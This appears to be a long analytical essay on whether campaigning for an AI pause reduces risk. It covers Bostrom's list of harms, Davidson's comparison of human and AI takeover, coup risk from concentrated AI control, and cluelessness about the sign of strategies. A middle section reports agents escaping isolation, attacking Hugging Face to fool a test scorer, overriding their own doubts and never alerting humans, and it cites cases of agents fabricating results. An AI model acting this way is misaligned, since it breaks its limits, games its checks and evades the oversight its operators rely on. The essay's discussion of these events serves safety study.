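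Both forecasts also depend on how far public opinion can move. Leicht assumes a Congress roughly like the current one. The reply cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose, which found AI growing in importance to voters faster than any other issue. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* argues that people who call a measure too extreme often forget to imagine how the public would react if it believed in the danger. A public that feared extinction might well insist on a treaty. Campaigners are betting that the public will come to fear extinction before Congress acts on voters' other complaints.

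Leicht would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent audits, and then pass narrow laws to fix whatever problems the auditors found. The critic asks what would happen if the auditors found that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable. Leicht does not specify the narrow laws, so his plan does not yet cover that case.

### Bostrom's fourteen harms

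*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the effort to bring one about, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. The working paper gives no probabilities for them. They arise at different stages, from the campaign to its result, and sorting them by stage shows which ones better drafting could prevent.

Four can happen even if no government enacts anything:

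- Governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to the strategic importance of AI, and countries compete harder.
- Some campaigners turn to extremism or violence, and opinion becomes too polarised for careful policy.
- AI companies and their allies unite to play down the risk, and safety researchers lose funding and influence.

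*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) argues that politicians treat spontaneous public concern as a sign of what many voters think. Leicht credits such concern with persuading 99 senators to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws. If wealthy donors were known to have organised the protests, politicians could dismiss even the sincere ones as manufactured. He also fears that opponents would blame respectable policy experts for the protesters' mistakes. Radicals sometimes make moderates look reasonable (the radical flank effect), but Leicht thinks this requires the public to see the two groups as separate, which is difficult when they share funders.

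Eight of Bostrom's harms come from the enacted version:

- The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people unwilling to pause again.
- Badly designed rules create paperwork that displaces real safety work.
- Development continues in secret or in less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security moves development into the military, with less oversight and a greater danger of a coup.
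- Countries cheat on a treaty, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict.
- A recession makes people more pessimistic and more hostile to each other.
- The world remains exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- The system that enforces the pause pushes society towards totalitarianism.

Some of these, such as a recession, may be harmful without changing whether campaigning for a pause lowers or raises AI risk. The military exemption is a more direct problem, because it could increase the risks of both AI takeover and human takeover.

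The last two harms depend on how, or whether, the pause ends. Hardware and algorithms may improve so much during the pause that suddenly releasing the accumulated capacity at its end is more dangerous than steady progress would have been. The pause may also never end. Bostrom suggests that officials might postpone resuming a little each time the date arrived. *Pause For Thought* gives a safety reason to fear a permanent halt. It puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but the chance of death or social collapse within a century without AI at over 50 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a society can recover from collapse, and *Pause For Thought* still favours short, carefully designed pauses.

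Better drafting could close a military exemption, but it cannot remove every harm at once. Bostrom points out that strict worldwide enforcement would make a permanent ban or a totalitarian system more likely, while loose enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states. He sees fewer dangers when a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. However, current leads last only a few months. He also thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if a mass movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. If he is right, the way people campaign affects both whether a law passes and how dangerous it is.

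### When a campaign fails

Bostrom concedes that calls for a pause may do good even if they fail. Governments and donors might fund more safety research as an acceptable alternative, or prepare more seriously for advanced AI. The 2023 letter is a small example. It failed to stop the companies but drew attention to the idea of slowing down, and any harm it did to the cause's credibility did not prevent more people from signing the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Nobody knows how many signatures or allies the cause would have had without the earlier letter.

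One commenter dismissed most of Bostrom's list as straw men. The commenter argued that bad regulation, secret development, military exemptions and cheating on a treaty were all ways of failing to get a pause. So was an overhang, the commenter said, because a successful pause would stop progress in hardware and algorithms too. The commenter also noted that governments control nuclear materials without global totalitarianism, and that the economy prospered before advanced AI existed.

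The definition does not help somebody who is deciding whether to campaign. Campaigners cannot guarantee that they will get the successful version, and any other outcome still has consequences. In the invented example, a domestic halt might not count as a pause, but leaving it out of the sum would make the campaign appear to lower the risk by 0.20 points when it actually raises it by 0.04. The commenter's list of replies also omits two of the harms that can occur even if no pause is enacted: the loss of credibility after unheeded warnings and the intensified competition between countries.

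The commenter's better argument is that even a failed pause may be safer than continuing at full speed. A partial halt could still slow the leading developers, and some safety advocates would welcome the delay from a data-centre moratorium on its own. If a failed pause is no more dangerous than no pause, Leicht's second-best argument fails, leaving only the harms of the campaign itself to weigh against the chance of a treaty. The commenter's claim needs evidence about how much a partial halt slows development, where the work goes and what researchers do with the time.

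## Whether takeover by humans would be worse than takeover by AI

Campaigners for a pause and their critics mostly agree that AI takeover is the outcome to prevent, but disagree about whether a pause would prevent it. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for the research group Forethought, compares what an AI might do after seizing power with what a person might do after seizing it with AI's help. Davidson leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad. If he is right, a policy that prevents many AI takeovers could still do more harm than good by making human takeovers more likely.

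How bad a takeover would be depends on more than who holds power. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by Bales, separates three things people could lose to AI: freedom from illegitimate control, the means to build a good life, and influence over the direction of civilisation. A human dictator could take the first two from nearly everybody. Humanity would keep the third in Bales's sense, since a human would still make the decisions, but almost nobody else would have a say. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each loss would be, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is a different case from a democracy losing it.

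### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins by comparing an average AI with an average person. People fall well short of their own moral standards, which he attributes to how they learned. Evolution favored selfishness and cruelty when they were advantageous. People still gain from subtler selfishness during their lives, because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all the time.

AI developers have more control over how their models behave. They first train a model on text that includes plenty of human malice, but then put a lot of effort into rewarding answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. They can also monitor what the model does and, to some extent, how it reasons. Davidson finds current models kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and he expects future ones to be better than the average person too. He is unsure how often developers will accidentally reward a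 superhuman AI for fooling them.

However, the comparison should be between an AI that would actually seize power and a person who would, rather than between the average AI and the average person, and this makes both look worse. If an AI seizes power, its developers' alignment methods have failed, perhaps completely. People also have a fair idea of what other people want but know much less about what future AI systems will want, so a bad surprise from AI could be much larger. A person who takes over the world is probably self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

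Davidson then argues that selection counts against AI less than it first seems to. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with good goals could have as much reason to take over as one with bad goals. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and not to seize power, is what would hold it back. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they gave it bad goals. He also doubts that an AI would care about something utterly alien, because he thinks people and AI systems use much the same concepts.

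Some dangers come mainly from humans, who sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no such wish, and developers will try not to train one into it. An AI able to take over would also have to be extremely competent, so Davidson thinks it would be less likely than a human ruler to cause a disaster by mistake, for example by mishandling threats. He concedes that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. A ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth might also have less reason to mistreat anyone.

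His main caveat is that future AI may be trained differently. Developers are running out of text from the internet, so a large share of later training may consist of tasks that a program scores automatically, such as writing software or playing games. These scores reward whatever makes an AI productive, so it might learn to make progress every minute, use resources well and avoid anything the task does not strictly require. If an AI took over with drives like these, it might spend the future on something almost worthless to people.

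Davidson still expects such an AI to have had some training in kindness and to create a lot of value by human standards. He suggests that developers could make this more likely by training it in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and evaluators would sometimes check how it treated them.

### The selection effect in numbers

The importance of selection depends on how those who seize power differ from those who don't. As a made-up example, suppose the moral values of people and of AI systems are each normally distributed on a scale where higher means kinder. People have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems have a mean of 1, so they are kinder on average, but a standard deviation of 2, because nobody knows what they will value.

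In the first version, everyone with values below −1 seizes power and nobody else does. That threshold is one standard deviation below average for both groups, so the worst 16 per cent of each seize power. On a normal curve, the bottom 16 per cent average 1.525 standard deviations below the mean. The humans who seize power average about −1.5, and the AI systems that do so average 1 − (2 × 1.525), or about −2.1. The AI systems that seize power have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI has better values on average, because AI values vary more.

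In the second version, seizure depends on corrigibility, as Davidson thinks it does. The human counterpart is respect for the law and for other people's rights. Those who seize power are now the 16 per cent of each group whose corrigibility is at least one standard deviation below average. How bad their values are depends on the correlation between corrigibility and values, which would be 1 if the two always moved together and 0 if they were unrelated:

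average values after takeover = group average − (1.525 × correlation × standard deviation)

The correlation might be 0.7 in humans, since people who break the law to gain power are often callous too, and 0.3 in AI, since developers might fail to make a model corrigible but still give it decent goals. The humans who seize power would then average about −1.1 (0 − 1.525 × 0.7 × 1) and the AI systems about +0.1 (1 − 1.525 × 0.3 × 2). The AI systems that seize power now average higher than the humans who do, although the averages for all humans and all AI systems haven't changed.

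The new order would hold even with quite a large error in the AI correlation, which would have to rise to about 0.68 to make the two level again. The order is more sensitive to the AI average. If automated training lowered that average from 1 to −0.2, slightly worse than the average person, AI would again be worse after a takeover.

Stronger selection among humans would have the opposite effect. Far fewer than 16 per cent of people would try to rule the world, and fewer still could succeed. If only people at least three standard deviations below average in corrigibility (about one in 740) did so, their values would average −2.3.

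Even correct averages would not show which takeover was worse, because an AI with only slightly strange values might kill everyone, while a vicious ruler might keep most people alive.

### Replies on LessWrong

Davidson also published *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, where it drew a long discussion. One reader found the arguments useful but thought they supported the view that human takeover would be better in expectation.

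Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, accepted Davidson's view only if alignment is easy. He thought it might be easy if developers kept to training on text plus a little human feedback. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had with o1, and thought this would probably make alignment much harder. Davidson answered that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely an AI takeover is, whereas he was asking how bad one would be. Hubinger replied that the difficulty of alignment affects both.

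Another commenter explained why it might, using an argument that Belrose's opponents also made. They argued that a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals. Training could not then distinguish good goals from bad ones, so the goals of any AI able to take over would be close to random. We would learn nothing more about an AI's goals from its taking over. In the example, the AI average would be far below 0 and the correlation would be zero. The low correlation would no longer count in AI's favor, because the systems that seized power would be just as bad as the rest.

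Davidson's conclusion depends on the average powerful AI having fairly good values, and people who expect alignment to be hard deny that it would. This objection weakens the conclusion more than any dispute about selection does.

Several commenters doubted that kind behaviour is evidence of kind values. One described Anthropic's model Claude as a character that an underlying AI plays when prompted to, and pointed out that users can persuade models to stop behaving well. Another replied that somebody who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person, and asked for evidence that Claude would change if it believed it had taken over the world. Researchers could stage such a situation, but a much more capable AI might recognise the test. A third commenter said that ruling the world is so unlike anything in training that past behaviour may be a poor guide to what an AI would do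 then.

One critic argued that AI is much more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone, because most of what people want once they have enough to eat involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. The opposing commenter replied that past conquerors needed the cooperation of others, but a ruler who could replace people with AI companions and workers, a power nobody has ever had, might kill most of them. The critic answered that even then the survivors might one day recover, whereas extinction is permanent.

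Human rulers also die and can change their minds. When someone objected that a dictator would ask a superintelligent AI how to make the regime permanent, the commenter who had made this point agreed that the answer might include immortality. Human takeover therefore has a real advantage over AI takeover if the regime breaks down before its ruler can make it permanent, but much less of one if it doesn't. For people who fear extreme suffering more than extinction, survival under a sadist might be the worst outcome. So some of the disagreement is about ethics, which experiments on AI can't resolve.

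A policy also prevents some kinds of takeover more than others. If a little more alignment research stops an AI takeover, alignment had probably nearly succeeded without it. One commenter noted that in such cases the AI would be more likely to have kept some human values, so its takeover would have been less bad than average.

### What the Hugging Face attack revealed about motives

Direct evidence on the values of AI systems is thin. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected experiments in which models played games that test cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people. In a repeated game about giving to others, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents stopped cooperating altogether. The contrast supports Davidson's assumption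 that AI values vary a lot. But the models had nothing to gain or lose, as the commenter conceded, and all are now old.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

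OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a shared storage area where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined the attack.

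The attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. Submitting those strings would have been enough, but the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a string they had not obtained properly, so they wanted to learn how to fool it.

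Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The reasons included getting information about the scorer or access to it (97 attackers), getting solutions or records of earlier attempts (89), a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials (66), and helping other agents (21). The categories did not include cruelty or revenge.

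The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it would have meant manipulating a person. Such doubts rarely stopped the agents. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, but concluded that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

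These motives fit Davidson's caveat better than his optimism. The agents were generous towards each other, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. But their shared goal was a passing score, and an AI that took over the world for a similar reason might do nothing worthwhile with it. The agents' behaviour also gives some support to his distinction between corrigibility and values, since they ignored limits but showed no desire to be cruel. Two models in one unusual test cannot establish how closely corrigibility and values are linked in AI generally.

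The count of motives is also uncertain, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the other model, which OpenAI used for research and did not intend to release. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

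This was not the only time agents had exceeded their instructions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents defied a user's wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Without the number of uneventful runs, we cannot calculate how often such cases occur.

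### How much human takeover would cancel the benefit

People who disagree about which takeover would be worse can still agree about many policies. Let a future with no takeover be worth 1 and a future with nothing of value, such as one after human extinction, be worth 0. Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse, so suppose AI takeover is worth 0.3 on average and human takeover 0.1.

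A measure that cuts the probability of AI takeover by 10 percentage points then gains 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7. Each point of human takeover that it adds costs 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It does net harm only if it adds more than 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.8 points. Other values give other limits:

| Value of AI takeover | Value of human takeover | Added points of human takeover that cancel a 10-point cut in AI takeover |
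|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 3.5 |

Reversing the ranking raises the limit on added human takeover risk from 7.8 to 12.9 points. Under either ranking, a measure that adds 2 points is worth having and one that adds 15 is harmful. Between the two limits, whether a measure helps or harms depends on which takeover is worse. The last row describes a human takeover far worse than extinction, such as one in which the ruler has people tortured. Someone who thinks that likely should accept much less added risk.

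The calculation assumes that the extra human takeovers replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. This is roughly right. If AI seizes a country on someone's orders and then hands over the power, alignment is apparently working, so an AI takeover was probably unlikely in that world anyway.

But a failed attempt at a human takeover could become an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI with a lot of power and could not easily have people monitor it. A misaligned AI might then keep the power it had seized. A measure that makes coups more tempting may therefore lose some of the 10 points it gained.

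### Licences, open weights and a national project

Forethought also studies coups that AI could make possible. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse to help. AI that did their work would remove this obstacle if it obeyed one leader regardless of the law. The danger grows if that leader's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, or if someone at an AI developer has secretly trained models to be loyal to him before the army and government adopt them.

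Measures that put fewer people in charge of frontier AI can therefore raise the risk of human takeover, but they can also greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover. If five developers each run an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control of a powerful AI, the chance that at least one loses control is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). Replacing them with a single developer with the same 5 per cent risk would lower the total by almost 18 percentage points, and that developer might take more care because it would have no domestic rival to race against. On the values in the table's first row, merging the five would do net harm only if it raised the risk of human takeover by more than about 13.7 percentage points.

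That benefit shrinks if the risks are not independent. Developers use similar methods, and if those methods don't work, a single project could fail just as the five would have. Concentrating development in one project helps most when catastrophe depends on whether particular developers are careless.

Supporters can also point out that control is already concentrated in a few companies, whose executives voters cannot remove. A public body overseen by courts and a legislature may be less likely to produce a dictator than a private company without that oversight. But rivalry between companies is also a check on their power, and Leicht counts it among the lucky features of the present situation. Whether a measure adds to the danger of a coup depends on which of these checks it removes and what it replaces them with.

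Licensing would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing the most capable models. Regulators could refuse careless applicants and attach conditions, such as letting outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. If several companies kept their licences, none would have exclusive control of these models, and audits might make a coup harder. The main danger is that a government could use licensing to favour loyal companies or punish others. Public criteria and a right of appeal would limit that danger, so of the three measures, licensing looks the least likely to help people seize power.

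Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone can run and alter them. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model after its release. Restricting these releases might prevent an AI takeover that began with a careless user. It would also deprive opposition parties, journalists and smaller countries of AI they could use without the permission of a company or government. It is unclear how much protection they would lose. A downloaded model is a weak defence against somebody with a better model and far more computing power, so the loss would matter most if open models remained nearly as capable as the best models.

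Protecting unpublished weights from theft involves less of a trade-off. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that anyone able and willing to break into a large AI company or the American government would probably be a worse ruler than a typical AI that took over. Better security would keep powerful models away from such people and make it harder for an AI to escape its developer's control by copying itself elsewhere.

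A single national project could do the most to reduce risk, but also the most to increase it. It would end the domestic race, and it could guard one set of weights instead of several and use any lead over other countries for safety research. But its director would have exclusive access to the most capable AI, which is the condition that most favours a coup. If the project belonged to the military, secrecy would weaken oversight further, as it would under a national-security exemption from a pause.

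The law could reduce this danger by giving the legislature and courts their own access to the project's AI and requiring several institutions to approve any change to its training. Developers could also train the AI to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the head of government. Such refusals are compatible with corrigibility as long as the AI still accepts correction and does not seize power itself. They would protect nobody if the leader could have the AI retrained, so control over training matters as much as the rules for using the AI.

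The enacted version of the proposal might keep the project but drop these safeguards. A government that wants exclusive control of frontier AI has strong reasons to accept the project and resist the safeguards.

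## Whether the sign of a strategy can be known at all

Measures that make AI takeover less likely can make human takeover more likely. Such trade-offs are one reason Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks nobody in AI safety can be confident of doing good. He has put the odds that a project helps rather than harms at "worse than 51/49".

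In a July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked whether people working on well-defined projects could be 60 per cent confident that they were helping, or only 51 per cent. Karnofsky replied that people always overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the figure gets closer to 50 as they discover more considerations. Researchers who find a way to detect a scheming AI might draw others away from a better method, give developers false confidence, or help a would-be dictator control his AI. Nearly any policy centralises power over AI or spreads it out, and either could be a mistake.

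Karnofsky was judging effects on the whole future over billions of years. He broadly agreed with Wiblin that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for narrower aims, such as doing work that people will be glad of in a few decades. He was also talking about one person's choice of project. He thought that doubling all the work on AI safety would have better odds than 51 to 49, because individual errors would partly cancel out.

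The cancelling depends on the errors being independent. Suppose each project has a 51 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of one unit of harm. With 100 independent projects, the chance that the total is positive is about 54 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about 98 per cent. But if every project relies on the assumption that slower AI progress is safer, and that assumption is false, 10,000 projects do more harm than one.

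Karnofsky's figure is an impression, and there are no results to check it against. Welsh and Rocque could count the harmful effects of crime prevention because evaluators had control groups and arrest records. AI safety has only a handful of past decisions to judge by, and people still disagree about whether those decisions helped.

### The disputed record

Fear of AI helped create three of the companies that now lead its development. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, already thought AI might wipe out humanity. Google bought DeepMind, and in 2015 a group including Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a non-profit, partly because they did not want Google alone to control the technology. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI 30 million dollars, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. In 2021 Amodei and others left OpenAI and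 founded Anthropic, intending to put more weight on safety.

Critics think each step made the race worse. DeepMind showed investors that general-purpose AI was a serious prospect, OpenAI gave Google a rival and made chatbots a mass-market product, and Anthropic added another competitor. All three attracted money and talent, which probably left less time for alignment research.

Defenders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic think others would have built the technology anyway. They say DeepMind gave people who took the danger seriously an early lead, and OpenAI kept Google from monopolizing the field, which matters to anyone who fears that people could use AI to seize power. Karnofsky defends Anthropic by arguing that a safety-minded company at the frontier can develop cheap precautions for rivals to copy, try out policies that regulators could later impose, and find out what advanced AI can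 do.

Karnofsky also expects that if everybody who shared his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He says many of the remaining developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, so they would welcome the departure and take over the investment. For the same reason, he rejects the comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. But his argument concerns people leaving a crowded industry in 2025, so it is little evidence of what would have happened if nobody had founded DeepMind in 2010, when far fewer people were trying to build such systems. Some rivals also share more of his concern than he suggests, since OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who asked for tools to slow AI development in the 2026 letter. Karnofsky has a stake in the answer because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

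The history of training from human feedback is just as contested. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method partly as safety work, because it lets developers teach a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. It made models better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, and it gave alignment researchers a working technique to study. It also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell, which drew a rush of investment into more capable models. Some critics add that the method rewards answers that look good to people, and so might teach a capable model to deceive them.

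These disputes are hard to settle for two reasons. Nobody knows how much later someone else would have founded a similar company or found a similar method. And even if everyone agreed that safety work had brought powerful AI forward by two years, they would still disagree about whether that was bad. People who want a pause count the lost time as harm, while Belrose would also count the benefit of having stronger models to study sooner. Deciding whether past safety work raised or lowered risk would therefore require settling much of the argument about a pause first.

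### Muehlhauser's change of view

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy held back from policy recommendations because, as he wrote in 2021, it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. He saw no consensus on whether it would be better to hasten AI or slow it down.

Two years later, in April 2023, he was willing to name some policies that he tentatively expected to help, in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. He thinks the United States generally regulates too much, but he considers ambitious regulation justified when half of the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance that it will lead to something as bad as human extinction. He added that his opinions assumed a particular strategic picture and might easily change.

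Expert alarm is a good reason to look for a policy, but it does not show which policies work. Greater danger increases both the benefit of a good policy and the harm from one with the wrong sign. Muehlhauser had therefore decided to act without fully resolving his doubt from 2021.

Some advocates find even this too timid. They argue that it is plainly better for a company to get a second opinion, for example from an auditor or an insurer, before it releases a model that cost a billion dollars. They say anyone who still claims not to know whether such a rule would reduce or increase risk should name a harm large enough to outweigh the benefit. This demand is reasonable, and it is hard to meet for mild rules. Opponents of a pause have met it by naming several such harms and explaining how each would come about.

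### Crucial considerations

Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an argument that could reverse the sign of a plan. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), he compares finding one to a hiker discovering that his compass needle has come loose. The hiker had been making small corrections to his course, but now he has no reason to think he is walking in roughly the right direction.

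Such arguments can pile up, each overturning the last. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine and energy.
2. Don't, because it could produce terrible weapons.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it eventually and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
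5. Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a big project starts, and a project that starts earlier will take longer to finish.
6. Oppose extra funding, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but not the other way round.
7. Don't oppose it, because that would alienate the scientists whose work one hopes to make safer.

Someone who stopped at any step would have had a sensible argument but might have been wrong about whether the strategy reduces or increases risk. The third step resembles the defence of Anthropic, and the seventh resembles Leicht's fear that campaigning will damage the cause's reputation.

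Bostrom thinks these reversals are common when people try to improve the distant future, and rarer in private life. Billions of people have tried to raise healthy families and have learned from the results, but nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence. He advises people to avoid hasty and irreversible acts, look for considerations they have missed, and change their plans by less than each new argument seems to justify, since another may soon support the opposite change. Despite this uncertainty, he guessed in 2014 that AI should arrive somewhat more slowly than it otherwise would, and that work on controlling it should go faster.

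Bostrom's advice against irrevocable acts gives reasons both for and against a pause. Building a superintelligence may be the least reversible thing anyone could do, which favours waiting. But he has also warned that a pause might never end, and a permanent pause would be irrevocable too.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

An act's consequences continue long after anyone can trace them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asks when this should worry us. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. You both get home slightly later, and so do the people you hold up. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and that child might become a murderous dictator.

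Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two deserve the same probability, so they cancel out in the act's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. One choice may well still turn out far worse than the other, but since nothing indicates which, the decision can depend on the foreseeable effects.

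Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect an act's further effects to be systematically better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives it saves, but saving them also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they give us no reason to treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

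The arguments in the previous sections suggest that a pause fits this description. It could reduce risk by giving researchers more time to work on alignment, or increase risk by creating a compute overhang. The evidence for each mechanism is different, and there is no common scale for comparing them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign will change the outcome by either +1 or −1. If its chance of doing good is 51 per cent, its expected value is

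0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−1) = +0.02

The expected value is small but positive, so the campaign is worth running if it costs less than that. Greaves considers another possibility, that the evidence does not justify any single figure. It might support only a range for the chance, such as 40 to 70 per cent. The expected value is −0.2 at 40 per cent and +0.4 at 70 per cent, so its sign is undetermined. The middle of the range, 55 per cent, would give +0.1, but using it would require a reason to prefer it to the other figures.

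Karnofsky assumes a single probability, however close to 50 per cent, so his view is less agnostic than this. But that probability still doesn't determine the sign of the expected value unless the possible good and harm are equally large. If the harm would be twice as great as the good, the campaign needs about a 67 per cent chance of success to break even.

Greaves discusses several rules for choosing what to do when a strategy's sign is undetermined. The most permissive rule allows an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, so it allows both campaigning and not campaigning. A stricter rule forbids any act that some alternative beats at even one probability in the range, so it forbids both. On a third rule, there is no fact of the matter about which act is permissible. Greaves tentatively finds that this third rule best explains why such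 choices feel so uncomfortable.

She is not sure that the problem is a deep one. People choose careers and decide whether to have children for conflicting reasons that they cannot weigh exactly, and most of them cope. A sceptic might say that a rational person settles on a probability and acts on it. Bostrom's point about feedback weakens the comparison, since someone choosing a career can see how it worked out for others. Even so, anyone who claims to be clueless about a campaign has to explain why the range for its probability of helping should extend below 50 per cent. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a range of 52 to 70 per cent would make the sign positive throughout.

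### Doing nothing and doing something robust

Not knowing whether a campaign would help or harm is no reason to prefer not campaigning, because the sign of that choice is also unknown. If the value of campaigning compared with not campaigning is between −0.2 and +0.4, the value of not campaigning compared with campaigning is between −0.4 and +0.2. However, the resources a campaign uses, money and people's working lives, are better known than its effects, and supporters who cannot say whether it helps have lost their main reason for providing them.

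Switching to a cause that seems more certain, such as global poverty, helps only people who are content to judge by nearer results. Greaves chose bed nets as her example because their long-run effects are so unclear, and Karnofsky agrees that the odds of bed nets doing more good than harm come very close to 50–50 if one counts all future generations. A campaigner who cares mainly about preventing an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years can also judge by nearer results. That removes many of the doubts about the distant future, but not the doubts about overhangs and foreign developers.

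Another reply is to look for measures that help under many assumptions. In the numerical example, a robust measure might have a 55 to 80 per cent chance of doing good. Its expected value could then be anywhere from +0.1 to +0.6, but it would be positive across that whole range.

Protecting AI models from sabotage may be a strategy whose sign can be known. Karnofsky compares it with protecting them from theft. If three of ten similar companies become impossible to rob, a thief can still steal from one of the other seven, so the world gains little. But if saboteurs corrupt the models at seven of the ten, the three uncorrupted models are still very valuable. Protection from sabotage also helps against takeover by either a person or an AI, because a model's hidden loyalty could serve either one.

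Wiblin objected even to this measure, because governments that fear a rival has sabotaged their AI might be less inclined to race to use it, and better protection would remove that fear. Karnofsky answered that frightened governments might race anyway. A measure can reasonably be called robust if no story about how it does harm is plausible enough to bring its chance of doing good below the break-even point. Requiring that nobody can think of such a story would rule out every measure. Wiblin's story probably isn't plausible enough to make this measure fail the test.

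Keeping options open is a less reliable form of caution than it sounds. A law that merely allows a government to halt AI development or take control of it may leave the decision to a later government, and Karnofsky points out that nobody knows who will be in power then.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Uncertainty about the sign becomes more dangerous when many people can act without each other's consent. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits because he thought they could do little harm. Others could have imported rabbits before him but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

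Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people who all want the common good each estimate the value of an initiative, and each will go ahead if their estimate is positive. Even if their estimates are right on average, one person is enough to carry out the initiative, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

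In their model, each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. Let the true value be −1, so that the initiative is harmful, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly seeing the initiative as good. The chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − 0.84ᴺ

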